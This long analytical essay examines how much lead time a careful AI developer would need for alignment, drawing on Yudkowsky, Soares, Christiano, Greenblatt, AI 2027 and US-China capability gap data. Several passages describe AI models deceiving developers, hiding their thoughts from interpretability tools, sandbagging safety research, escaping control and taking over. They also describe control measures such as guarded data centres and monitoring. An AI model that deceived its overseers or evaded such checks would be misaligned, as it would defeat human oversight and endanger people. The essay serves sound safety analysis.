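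The company would also have to hire people willing to break into other companies and destroy their property. Critch notes that its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might slip out with a copy of the AI and use it against the company. He also expects that a team holding such a weapon would feel pressure to use it before rivals could stop it or defend themselves, which is a bad frame of mind for spending the remaining months on safety.

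Critch accepts that the world must somehow stop dangerous projects, but he doesn't think this means the first company to build AGI must do it alone. Well before it builds AGI, the company will probably have systems with surprising abilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Governments could then act. He uses the term "pivotal process" for a change that many institutions bring about together. His example is a far more secure internet, along with a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment running a rogue AI. Several states and companies would each design or install part of it. He doesn't predict success, but he thinks trying this would be safer and more practical than leaving everything to one laboratory.

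Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had written about burning all GPUs in order to be frank about how scary such plans are. Other readers added that the network might wrongly detect a rogue AI in Russia or China and strike there, and that software complicated enough to recognise a rogue AI might be complicated enough for that AI to hack. Critch's version removes the fear that one company will seize control, but a worldwide network still needs every country's consent, or force against those that withhold it.

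Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks the search for a pivotal act is a mistake. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he replies that aligned AI can shorten the dangerous period through smaller steps, none of which has to save the world by itself. It can speed up alignment research, provide convincing demonstrations of the risk, and take up opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise have used to grow. The last of these is close to what Karnofsky expects from releasing safe systems quickly.

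Christiano also doubts that a pivotal act could be as modest as Yudkowsky imagines. A company with enough power to take away the world's advanced chips could impose any other policy it liked, and governments would see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks ordinary political work has a better chance, though success would be historically unusual. But he agrees with Yudkowsky that a policy of not building powerful AI is hard to achieve, because states have often failed to cooperate when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to cheat was smaller.

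### How a team could use up its lead

In *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, written in 2017 and published in 2022, Nate Soares imagines a team called DeepAI that broadly understands how to build AGI. If it were reckless, the team could have a system improving itself within a year. Soares asks what might use up the team's lead by forcing it to stop and redesign or retrain large parts of the system.

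The team might want an alarm that goes off when the system thinks about something forbidden, but find that the system's thoughts are spread over many parts that nobody knows how to monitor. It might forbid the system to think about deceiving people, then discover that the system can no longer ask them clarifying questions. In another of Soares's examples, blocking reasoning about geopolitics stops the whole system from working, because some part had been using imaginary geopolitical questions to manage its internal resources. The system may pursue the wrong goal while the team has no way to point it at the right one. Parts that worked well together may stop doing so as the system becomes more capable. Or the team may learn shortly before deployment that outsiders can easily trick the system, and spend many months making it more robust.

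Soares emphasises that noticing a fault is not enough. A team that removes each symptom as it appears may eventually stop seeing warning signs without making the system any safer. He also warns against reading too much into the list, which he calls the narrow output of one person on one day. He thinks the real trouble would come earlier. The team may have a tool that partly reveals what the system is thinking, see that the system is trying to kill all humans, and have no idea how to change that. Training the system until the tool stops finding such thoughts would mainly teach it to think them where the tool doesn't detect them.

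Some of these examples now look dated. Soares worried that a system might not be able to phrase its questions in terms humans understand, but today's language models learn human language before almost anything else. Reading a model's internal reasoning reliably is still hard, though. The list also gives no probabilities, so it shows how a lead could disappear but not that it must.

According to an introduction to the list, Soares and Yudkowsky think a successful developer would need to be highly safety-conscious, hope to reach AGI with more than a year of lead time, including ideas it had never published, and keep its secrets well enough not to lose that lead immediately. By this standard, the leads that Amodei described in 2026 are already too short, even America's over China. A developer may also need more than a year, since three faults that each take six months to repair take eighteen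 months if the team has to repair them one after another.

### Work that more researchers cannot speed up

Soares thinks it matters a great deal whether the steps of a research problem must be done one after another. In another 2022 essay, he imagines that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. The team can divide 900 of them among 180 people, who would finish in five years. The other 100 consist of four problems that take 25 years each, because every step depends on the one before. Four more people could work on these problems at the same time, but they would still need 25 years.

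If AGI is 26 years away, the researchers finish a year early. If something brings AGI two years closer, they finish a year late, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work. Soares is arguing against people who improve AI capabilities now and justify it by saying that this also helps alignment or that they will stop when the danger is close. They expect many more talented people to work on alignment once dangerous systems exist. Soares replies that those people will have only a handful of years, however many of them there are.

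Soares's examples of work that many researchers can do side by side include studying how an existing system behaves. Developing a new theory is harder to divide. He doubts that a bigger staff would have produced general relativity sooner, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, because somebody had to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. Fields also tend to grow around slightly wrong ideas until a new generation, well trained but less attached to them, finds better ones. If alignment needs three such rounds, he thinks five years will be too few, however large the field becomes.

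A careful leader gains time from its lead and can move engineers from capability work to safety, as Anthropic did during its delay. In Soares's model, however, adding people speeds up only the safety work that can be divided among them. A six-month lead would provide six months for the rest, whether the company had fifty safety researchers or five thousand.

The 25 years are an assumption, and Soares says his real view is more complicated. One reader objected that his examples came from mathematics and theoretical physics, whereas engineers can divide their work much more easily, as they do in wartime. Another replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. In an essay from Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, a researcher argues that the limit can move. In this account, all technological progress depends on whichever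 is scarcer, the resources for research or the means of dividing the work and combining the results. Teams of AI agents could improve those means. AI researchers that think faster than humans might shorten even the work that must happen in sequence, so any estimate of the necessary lead depends heavily on what they can do.

Building more capable AI may also involve steps that depend on each other. If so, a rival can't close the gap just by spending more, and the leader's advantage lasts longer. Soares's argument works best if alignment needs a long sequence of new ideas and capability research needs mostly money and chips. He believes this, but the thousand-year example assumes it rather than supporting it.

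### Errors that science had time to correct

In Soares's example, a long enough pause would solve the problem. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even time might not be enough to align artificial superintelligence (ASI). By the year 500, they write, scholars had agreed that the Sun went around the Earth. When Copernicus proposed the opposite a thousand years later, most scholars rejected it. The consensus gave way only after Galileo saw moons around Jupiter through his telescope.

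Astronomers could be wrong for centuries and still recover, but researchers who settle on a wrong theory of how to align a superintelligence will discover the error when the superintelligence kills them. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would probably solve the problem in a hundred years if it could try as often as it liked. They think it would very likely settle on the wrong answer if it had three hundred years but no chance to see what happens when an AI becomes radically smarter.

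If they are right, no company could hold a lead long enough to finish the safety work. A worldwide halt would not be enough either if researchers only spent it thinking longer in the same way, which helps explain why Yudkowsky and Soares want to enhance human intelligence first.

The analogy also supports a more hopeful reading. Galileo got his evidence from a new instrument, and he could observe Jupiter without endangering anyone. Christiano similarly hopes that alignment researchers can build small examples of AI systems that go wrong, improve their tools for reading a model's internal workings, and learn from failures that harm no one. He accepts that the first attempt with a catastrophically dangerous system has to succeed, but thinks people can learn useful things before then.

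Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that weaker systems may not have the faults that matter, such as deceiving developers in order to look aligned. If deception appears neither unusually early nor unusually late, he estimates that about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems will first show up after it has begun to deceive. Christiano replies that researchers can provoke and study deception in advance. He argues that solving it would let them see the other problems, which hardly matter if they can't solve it.

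Yudkowsky and Christiano also expect different kinds of progress. Yudkowsky expects sudden jumps in ability that break several safeguards at once. Christiano expects developers to train each system a little beyond the last, and expects AI to be speeding up alignment research by the time it can double the pace of AI research generally. On Christiano's view, a leader could use its lead for several short pauses, each with a better system to study and better AI help. On Yudkowsky's view, developers would have to finish most of the alignment work before the jump, without having seen the system it is for.

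Christiano is not especially confident that things will go well. Companies can make valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it before they go on. He thinks this makes the problem much harder institutionally but not much harder scientifically. He would therefore mostly doubt whether a careful leader would spend its lead on safety, while Yudkowsky first doubts that any lead would be enough. Christiano says nobody knows yet how hard alignment itself is. Society has put very little effort into the problem, and he doesn't think MIRI's failure to find a formula for an AI that lets people shut it down is much evidence that one can't exist.

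A leader's ability to protect others matters most if alignment is fairly easy. Suppose alignment adds 10% to the cost of a project. If safe AI can also protect people from dangerous AI, a lead of a few months may be enough and the careful leader's strategy could work. If it can't, the leader will still build a safe system in time, but governments will have to make every later developer pay the extra 10% too. That rule would cost each developer little but would need worldwide enforcement.

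If alignment takes decades, or requires learning from failures that nobody would survive, the leader never gets a safe system to protect anyone with. Good intentions and a lead of two years instead of six months would then make little difference. Someone who believes this has to hope for a halt that covers every developer, including those who see no danger.

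## Estimates of the lead a careful developer needs

Nobody can yet measure how hard alignment is, but several people have estimated how much time a careful developer would need for it. Their estimates range from a few months to more than ten years, and some also give the chance of disaster for each amount of time. Most are personal judgements by people who know the field. Calculation plays only a small part, for example in estimating how long a treaty could hold out against a hidden project.

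### Greenblatt's plans

Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt was the second most accurate AI forecaster of 2025 out of 413 entries. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) considers different levels of political will, meaning how much companies and governments are prepared to give up to avoid losing control of AI. For each level, he describes a plan, the time it allows for safety work, and his estimate of the chance that AI takes over anyway.

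| Plan | Political will | Time for safety work | Chance of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments make a strong international agreement that mostly ends the race | About 10 years | 7% |
| B | The US government makes a longer American lead one of its top security priorities | 1 to 3 years | 13% |
| C | The leading company will spend much of its lead on safety, with little government help | Some of a lead of 2 to 9 months | 20% |
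| D | The leading company doesn't take the risk seriously in practice, but 10 to 30 employees do | No slowdown; about 3% of the company's compute | 45% |

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* uses the same plan letters, but for a president's options. In its Plan C, the American government regulates companies lightly enough to stay ahead of China, whereas in Greenblatt's Plan C, a company uses its own lead for safety. That lead counts only against developers who are less willing to use theirs this way. If the runner-up is just as careful, the leader can measure its lead over the next company that is less careful, much as Karnofsky treats the cautious companies as a group.

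Greenblatt also put the chance of situation A at 5%, B at 10%, C at 25% and D at 45%. The remaining 15% goes to a situation with even less will than D, in which he puts the chance of takeover at 75%. Weighting the risk in each situation by its probability gives a total of about 38%, which is consistent with his overall estimate of roughly 40% in 2026. By takeover he means that misaligned AIs gain power or resources in ways people would reasonably consider illegitimate. Many people might survive some of these outcomes, though he thinks a violent takeover that kills most humans is a central case.

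The biggest drop in the table, 25 percentage points, is between D and C. The leading company could have the same lead in both cases, but in C it uses some of it. Going from C to B adds a year or two and removes 7 points, while going from B to A adds about eight years and removes 6. On these figures, the leader's willingness to use its lead matters much more than whether the lead is six months or two years.

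The extra eight years can't account for all of the last 6 points, because the plans differ in more than time. For instance, an international agreement also removes the pressure to hurry. Even if the extra years did account for all 6 points, they would reduce the risk by only 0.75 points a year on average, and presumably by less in the later years. Carlsmith estimated that a year's delay has to reduce the risk by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 point to be worthwhile. A ten-year slowdown is too long if the threshold is 1 point, but easily worthwhile if it is 0.1. Greenblatt didn't derive his percentages from a model, and small changes to them would alter the comparison.

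### A three-month lead for Anthropic

In 2026, Greenblatt commented on Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thought it strongly implied that Anthropic could go ahead without unreasonable risk if it had a small lead and used it to build powerful AI more carefully. He disagreed. He put the chance of takeover at perhaps 20% with a three-month lead, the same as his figure for Plan C, and called that lead an optimistic assumption for Anthropic. He thought a lead of two or three years, well spent on safety, would make the risk substantially lower, but he didn't expect Anthropic to get one and guessed that Amodei didn't either.

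One reader replied that the essay hadn't given that impression. Amodei hardly discusses the difference between being three months ahead and three months behind, and he writes that he believes legislation is the only solution. The reader inferred that Amodei sees significant risk even when the leading company is responsible. On this reading, legislation is meant to make the least responsible developers behave about as well as Anthropic and to keep commercial pressure from getting worse.

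The reader did find a narrower claim in Amodei's essay, that Anthropic's own models would pose little danger if the company could keep devoting its current share of effort to safety. The reader agreed with Greenblatt that this could very plausibly be false, because as models improve, Anthropic might have to raise that share enormously or accept a substantial risk that its own model takes over. Greenblatt and the reader disagreed about what Amodei had written, but neither thought a small lead and the current level of effort would be enough.

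Greenblatt expects a high risk even from a careful company because he doesn't think current methods would work on AI that is vastly more capable than people. Such systems might take actions that no human could understand, let alone correct. He also expects them to arrive quickly once AI does the research, perhaps after many years' worth of progress in a single year. The models at the end of that year may work quite differently from today's, so good behavior in today's models would be little evidence that the later ones will behave well.

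### Two months or two years

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States needs a "healthy lead" over China. He expected that AI systems able to replace AI researchers might make ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less. A country with a rival close behind during that year would be afraid to slow down, even after noticing a problem. He thought having a two-year lead instead of a two-month one could easily be decisive, because the United States could give up part of the longer lead to get safety right but would have no margin for safety with the shorter one.

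Aschenbrenner did not base either lead on an estimate of how long the safety work would take. He chose one that is plainly too short and another that leaves room to act. The American lead that Amodei described in late 2026 falls between them, so the comparison does not show whether it is long enough. Aschenbrenner also expected the US government to be running the American project by the time the lead was needed. One authority could then decide to use the national lead for safety work, which no single company can do now.

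*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors, describes a short lead in much more detail. The leading American company, called OpenBrain, starts 3 to 9 months ahead of its competitors. In early 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of its best model, and by autumn the leading Chinese developer, DeepCent, is only about two months behind. OpenBrain's researchers then find evidence that their newest AI, Agent-4, is misaligned. A committee of officials and company leaders must decide whether to keep using it, and the story splits into two endings.

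In the race ending, the committee carries on because China is close behind. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves its own aims, the successor wins the government's trust, and within a few years it kills nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside alignment researchers. They catch it lying, shut it down, go back to a weaker model, and train new systems whose reasoning people can read. About half a year later they have a superintelligence that does what the committee wants, which leaves a handful of people with enormous power.

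A two-month lead would hardly have been enough for this work. OpenBrain can do the safety research without falling behind DeepCent because the government also gives it the computing power of the other American companies. The outcome then depends on the committee noticing the problem, voting the right way and having this extra compute. The theft matters just as much, since without it OpenBrain would have had more time when it found the problem.

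The slowdown ending shouldn't count as evidence that such a short lead is enough. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote the race ending first, as the outcome they found plausible, and added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They call much of the scenario "guesswork", although trend extrapolations, expert feedback and wargames informed it. Mowshowitz compares the slowdown ending to a desperate last-second pass in American football. One author has said that the team first tried to write an ending closer to what they would endorse, in which both countries' leading projects stop and sign a treaty, and researchers take one to twenty years to solve alignment.

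### A plan for one careful company

Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) takes the point of view of a single fictional developer, Magma. Magma first improves its models as fast as it can, until they speed up AI research considerably. During this time its safety staff mostly prepare, by warning outsiders about the risks, working out how to get good safety research from AI systems, and getting ready for very strict security.

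Magma would wait to use its lead because a month of safety research will achieve far more when capable AI systems can do most of it. If Magma used up its lead early, only its human researchers could do the work, and they would be studying models that weren't very dangerous. Once the AI systems are good enough, Clymer sees three outcomes that Magma could reasonably aim for. Its AIs could become trustworthy and able enough to take over safety research from people. The main developers could agree on a long pause. Or Magma could give up its place in the race, which he calls self-destruction, for example by warning about the dangers so loudly that it can no longer compete.

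Only the first of these outcomes is the careful leader's strategy. A long pause is collective restraint, and giving up the race is what Carlsmith calls dropping out. Clymer's plan therefore includes something for the leader to do if its lead is too short. The plan's weakness is that Magma speeds up the race for years and then has to stop when it has the most to lose by stopping. Magma also has to recognise that moment while its models are improving quickly, and its investors will be used to the opposite policy.

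In 2022 Karnofsky described a version of the Magma scenario in which the company could, within about a year, build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Magma would then have between six months and two years before anyone else was likely to deploy something similar. Eli Lifland, later one of the writers of *AI 2027*, estimated a 25% chance that Magma would avoid an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and Charlotte Siegmann estimated 56%.

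Greenblatt's estimates for leads of similar length are 13% and 20%. Some of that gap may arise because Lifland and Siegmann imagined a field that had to align such systems with what it knew in 2022. But even these two, working on the same case together, differed by 31 percentage points. They also expected extra effort to help little. Lifland thought that doubling the work on reducing AI risk would change the risk by about 3% of its value, or around 2 percentage points, and Siegmann thought it would change it by about 0.4%. If they were right, a few more months would not be enough for Magma to avoid a bad outcome either.

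### Why Kokotajlo wants more than a year

Kokotajlo has since given a much longer estimate than the slowdown ending suggests. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he says three months is nowhere near enough, even with expert-level AI helping. He thinks the work will probably take more than a year. If only humans did the research, he doubts a decade would be enough. His most hopeful estimate is a few years, which assumes about a billion AI researchers that are as good as human ones, think a hundred times as fast, and are honestly trying to help.

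He gives several reasons. One is what Karnofsky calls the King Lear problem, that a misaligned AI may hide its faults until it is too late to fix them. Like Carlsmith, he also expects developers to have to stop more than once. The basic design of AI may change several times before superintelligence, with several training runs for each design, and any run could go badly enough that developers have to start again. Some safety measures may also always slow development, just as seat belts and airbags always cost money.

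Repeated interruptions are the best reason here for wanting a long lead, because a leader can estimate roughly how long each one would take. Anthropic's delay in late 2026, for instance, used up at least six weeks. The argument about hidden faults is harder to turn into a length of time, because waiting alone won't reveal them. The developer needs better tools for looking inside the model, and Kokotajlo's estimate depends on how soon somebody invents them.

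Kokotajlo estimates that the few months *AI 2040*'s Plan C allows are not enough, which is a large part of why his group prefers an agreement with China. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, another member of the group, says development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments follow Plan A. The group gives a 5 to 20% chance that anything like Plan A happens, and Kokotajlo expects that in reality people won't solve the problems in time.

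The ten years mostly reflect how long a slowdown could last, rather than how long alignment takes. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027* and parts of *AI 2040*, explains that the most important limit is that agreements break down. The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, but by his count the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He therefore wants the two governments to finish what they need the agreement for within a decade or two.

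Cheating sets another limit, which the group did calculate. It expects inspectors to find at least 98.5% of existing AI chips. It estimates that if China secretly used the remaining 1.5% to train the most dangerous AI it could, China would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, and so gain a decisive advantage. If inspectors missed more chips, the safe period would be shorter. Alexander also mentions two limits that Carlsmith raised: better chips and algorithms bring dangerous AI within reach of smaller projects, and waiting prolongs other risks, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

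These limits are hard to reconcile with another part of Plan A, which, according to 80,000 Hours, allows the pause to continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment. That rule is right if the danger is as great as Kokotajlo thinks, but Alexander argues that an indefinite pause probably wouldn't last. If solving alignment took twenty-five years, the two governments might have to decide whether to go ahead with AI they didn't trust because a hidden project was catching up.

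### What a month of lead is worth

The amount of progress a lead of a given number of months represents depends on how fast AI is advancing. If Aschenbrenner is right that automated AI researchers could fit ten years of progress into one, each month would bring as much change as ten months do now. A three-month lead would then equal two and a half years of progress at the current pace, all of which the leader would have to make safe. Even at a big company with many safety projects, methods could be unsuited to the newest model by the time the company finished testing them.

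Later months are more useful in another respect, because the AI systems helping with safety research will be better. A system that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person does more than eight years' thinking in a month, which is why Clymer wants Magma to save its lead until such systems exist. But faster thinking can't shorten some work, such as training runs. If a safety team has to retrain a large model from scratch and the run takes three months, a two-month lead is too short. As Soares argued, some of the thinking may also have to happen in a fixed order.

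The lead a developer needs also depends on how much of the company works on safety. The concerned employees in Greenblatt's Plan D get about 3% of the compute. A leader that gave safety 60% of its compute for one month would run as many experiments as those employees could in twenty months. It would also get more from the month if it already knew which experiments to run, had assigned its best researchers to them, and had settled who could order a stop.

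A month of lead also helps less if rivals are copying the leader's methods or stealing its weights. Greenblatt's 20% for a three-month lead therefore covers a wide range of possible companies. One that used its three months badly, at the wrong time, could be little better off than the company in Plan D.

### Spending compute instead of months

A leader with more compute than its rival may be able to slow down without losing any of its lead. In his comment on Amodei, Greenblatt suggested that democracies devote only as much compute and other resources to making AI more capable as their adversary does, and use the rest for safety.

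Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and its rival has 20, all of which the rival uses to improve its models. If the leader also uses 20 units to improve its models, the two advance at about the same rate, provided that their researchers are equally good and neither can copy the other. The leader then keeps its lead and has 80 units left for safety work, about 27 times as much as the 3% in Plan D would give it.

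The leader has also slowed down, since it uses only a fifth of the compute it could have used for capability research. The calendar time this adds depends on how research speed scales with compute. If speed is proportional to compute, research takes five times as long. But research also needs ideas and people, so speed might instead follow the square root of compute, and research would then take a little more than twice as long. The table gives the time that one stage of AI development would take in each case.

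| Time at full compute | With a fifth of the compute, if speed is proportional to compute | With a fifth of the compute, if speed follows the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 60 months | 27 months |
| 1 month | 5 months | 2.2 months |

In the first row, the leader gets at least another 15 months, which is longer than any lead a company is likely to have. The second row shows what might happen once AI systems do the research. That stage takes only a month at full speed, so the same cut adds one to four months. With a tenfold cut, the stage would take three to ten months. Greenblatt similarly concludes that people may most want to slow down once AI has automated AI research, when progress is naturally much faster, so cutting compute five- or tenfold wouldn't give them much calendar time. He still expects a compute lead to allow a moderate slowdown.

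Some evidence supports the assumption that progress depends heavily on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) study the time horizon of AI agents, which is the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Both this horizon and training compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. They combine that fact with a model of how spending on compute leads to better algorithms, and derive that the horizon's growth must be proportional to the growth of compute. If compute grew half as fast, the horizon would too. Unlike Greenblatt's percentages, this result could be checked against later data, although they describe their own experimental evidence as limited.

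But their model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software so quickly that progress keeps accelerating without more chips. Greenblatt fears that less compute will gain little time in that case. The derived figure therefore applies to the years before AI takes over the research, and nobody has a similarly well-supported figure for the period afterwards.

A government could impose the same kind of cut on several companies together. Kokotajlo suggests, for example, that companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) starts with a temporary ban on improving the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. One way to enforce the ban would be to require companies to spend all their compute on running existing models.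 Greenblatt mentions a cruder option, in which two countries each destroy a large part of their compute. Neither country gains on the other, and inspectors can verify that chips are gone more easily than they can verify what a country does with them. Destroying compute would slow both countries only moderately if AI were already doing the research, for the same reason as in the table.

The table leaves out one advantage for the leader. If AI systems speed up capability research, they should speed up safety research as well, and the leader has four times as much compute for safety as for capabilities. The leader might then get a great deal of safety work done in two extra months. How much this makes up for the lost time depends on whether AI systems can be trusted to do that work.

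### AI systems as safety researchers

Nearly everyone who thinks a few years or less could be enough is counting on AI to do most of the safety work. In *AI 2040*, governments let AI improve until it matches the best human experts in the mid-2030s, then pause its development and put billions of copies to work on alignment. Alexander thinks these copies could contribute tens of billions of researcher-years. By comparison, Soares's example of alignment as a research problem took a thousand researcher-years in total.

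Kokotajlo expects even a billion fast AI researchers to need a few years. With that much labour, a shortage of researchers would not slow the work, so he must expect most of the time to go on steps that can't be done in parallel, such as training runs and ideas that depend on earlier results, or on humans checking the work. Three years at a hundred times human speed is 300 years of thinking, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubted that would be enough without a way to learn from failures. To do better, the AI researchers would need to learn from experiments on safe systems, as Christiano hopes they can.

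AIs that do the research may themselves be misaligned. A misaligned AI could do poor work on purpose or propose a method that would leave its successors free to pursue their own aims. Alexander answers that developers wouldn't have to trust the AIs at first. The developers would keep the AIs in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying out the weights would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them, and human monitors would investigate anything suspicious. Because nobody would be racing, developers would have no reason to adopt designs whose reasoning people can't read.

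The AIs would first research how to make themselves more trustworthy, and only later work on aligning superintelligence. Researchers would also deliberately build some misaligned systems and study them under strict controls, to learn how well such systems can hack or manipulate people. Alexander admits that none of these safeguards would contain a superintelligence, so the developers have to keep their AIs at expert level while the research goes on.

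Staying at expert level is difficult for a company acting alone. A leader with a three-month lead could hold its models there for three months before a less careful rival overtook it, but Kokotajlo estimates that the AIs would need years. The leader could use its compute advantage to hold them there a little longer, but probably not ten times longer. Clymer's plan has the same difficulty, which may be why two of his three acceptable outcomes don't depend on Magma staying ahead.

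Soares doubts that even Plan A would leave enough time, because he thinks its method would fail. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he says humans and AIs working together on alignment are likely to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest finding would probably be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, which people who had spent years and a great deal of money on the project wouldn't want to hear. He still sees some value in the attempt, because it might produce evidence that persuades governments to shut everything down.

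Greenblatt is more hopeful about AI doing safety research, though he says it could fail for various reasons. He called Plan A the best plan anyone had written up, and added that it would still help if governments carried it out only partly or not very well. Soares and Greenblatt might both prefer ten years to three months, but Soares wants the time to find out that the project should stop, while Greenblatt wants it to finish the project.

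## How far ahead the leading developers are

In January 2025, many people concluded that the United States had lost its lead over China. DeepSeek, then an obscure Chinese company, had just released R1, a model that seemed to rival the best American ones. According to 80,000 Hours, DeepSeek claimed to have spent only $6 million on training, while American companies were spending tens of millions. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's Sputnik moment. The chip company Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, the biggest one-day loss in US stock market history.

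DeepSeek's R1 was good, but China hadn't caught up with the United States. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which R1 gets 139.3. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, gets 135.3, and its o1, from December, gets 142.3. So R1 had passed the best American models of four months earlier, but not the best one of the month before. No Chinese model held the top score from 2023, when Epoch's data begins, to the end of 2025.

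R1 also mattered less commercially than the stock market suggested. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think this changed in the summer of 2026, when two Chinese models, Zhipu AI's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic earns its money from.

### Turning scores into months

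To measure the gap in time, Epoch takes the best Chinese model on a given day and looks for the last time the best American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024, a gap of 14 months. That is the longest gap in Epoch's data up to December 2025, where the shortest is four months and the average is seven.

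The size of the American lead depends on when the count starts. Zhipu's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, has almost exactly the same score as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. No American model was clearly better than GPT-5 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Zhipu was therefore eight months behind if the count starts when an American company reached GPT-5's level, and less than five if it starts when an American company surpassed it. The lead shrinks between advances, so a company that pauses straight after a big advance has more time before rivals catch up than one that pauses just before the next.

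A measured gap also describes the past, but a careful developer needs to know how long its rival *will* take to reach the developer's present level. OpenAI couldn't have known in March 2023 that it had a 14-month lead over China. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and nobody could tell from the 3.4-month gap how long Zhipu would need to reach that score.

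### The lead between American companies

American companies are only a few months apart, and the lead often switches between them. On Epoch's index, Google took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and OpenAI overtook it 23 days later. Google regained the lead on 19 February 2026 and held it for two weeks. The table gives each company's best public model at the end of May 2026, using Epoch's scores. It converts points into months using Epoch's estimate that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

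| Company | Best public model | Score | Months behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro (23 April) | 159.4 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February) | 156.6 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 (16 April) | 156.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark (8 April) | 155.1 | 3.6 |

Comparing release dates gives a similar result, since Anthropic came within a point of Gemini 3.1 Pro eight weeks after Google released it. Epoch's ranges for GPT-5.5 Pro (155.8 to 167.5) and Claude Opus 4.7 (153.1 to 164.1) overlap, so even these small gaps are uncertain and some of the ranking may be due to chance.

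By late 2026, the order had changed again. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In November, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks. If its lead over the next American company was about as long as OpenAI's had been in May, the delay would use up at least half of that lead.

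### The American lead over China

Newspapers often give the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June 2026, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily put it at around 3%, also a record low, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

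These percentages are compatible with a gap of six or seven months. In Epoch's data for December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3. The difference is less than 6%, but at 14 points a year it is about seven and a half months of progress. The percentage also depends on where the scale begins. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the gap would be 16% but still about seven and a half months.

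A change in a single measure over time is better evidence. The gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence had averaged 10 to 15% over the previous year and was still 9% in May, so Chinese models did gain ground that summer. The analysts pointed to GLM-5.2, which had reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software largely on its own. Kimi K3 followed in July and nearly equalled Anthropic's most advanced model, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article.

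Businessweek also ran its own test with the evaluation company Vals AI, giving seven models the same instructions for building an online coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly. Kimi K3 cost $11.91 to use and Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99. These results are useful for choosing a model for a similar job, but they are little evidence of how far ahead the leading developers are, because a task that most models complete perfectly can't show which of those models is more capable.

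Late in the year, there were reports that the gap was widening. In September, Mozilla had estimated that open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, were three to six months behind. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could now be as long as nine months, because the US government has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American companies have made their models harder to copy. Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 points, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

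The case for nine months is weaker than it looks, though. That figure is a forecast that assumes the measures against copying will work. Artificial Analysis had also just changed its tests, which slightly lowered the Chinese models' scores. And the article cites Epoch's gap of six to seven months as if it applied to intelligence in general, but Epoch's *Open-weight models* gives that figure only for cyber capabilities. Six to seven months is still the better-supported estimate of the overall gap. 80,000 Hours estimates six and a half, and David Sacks, until recently President Trump's AI adviser, has said six to nine.

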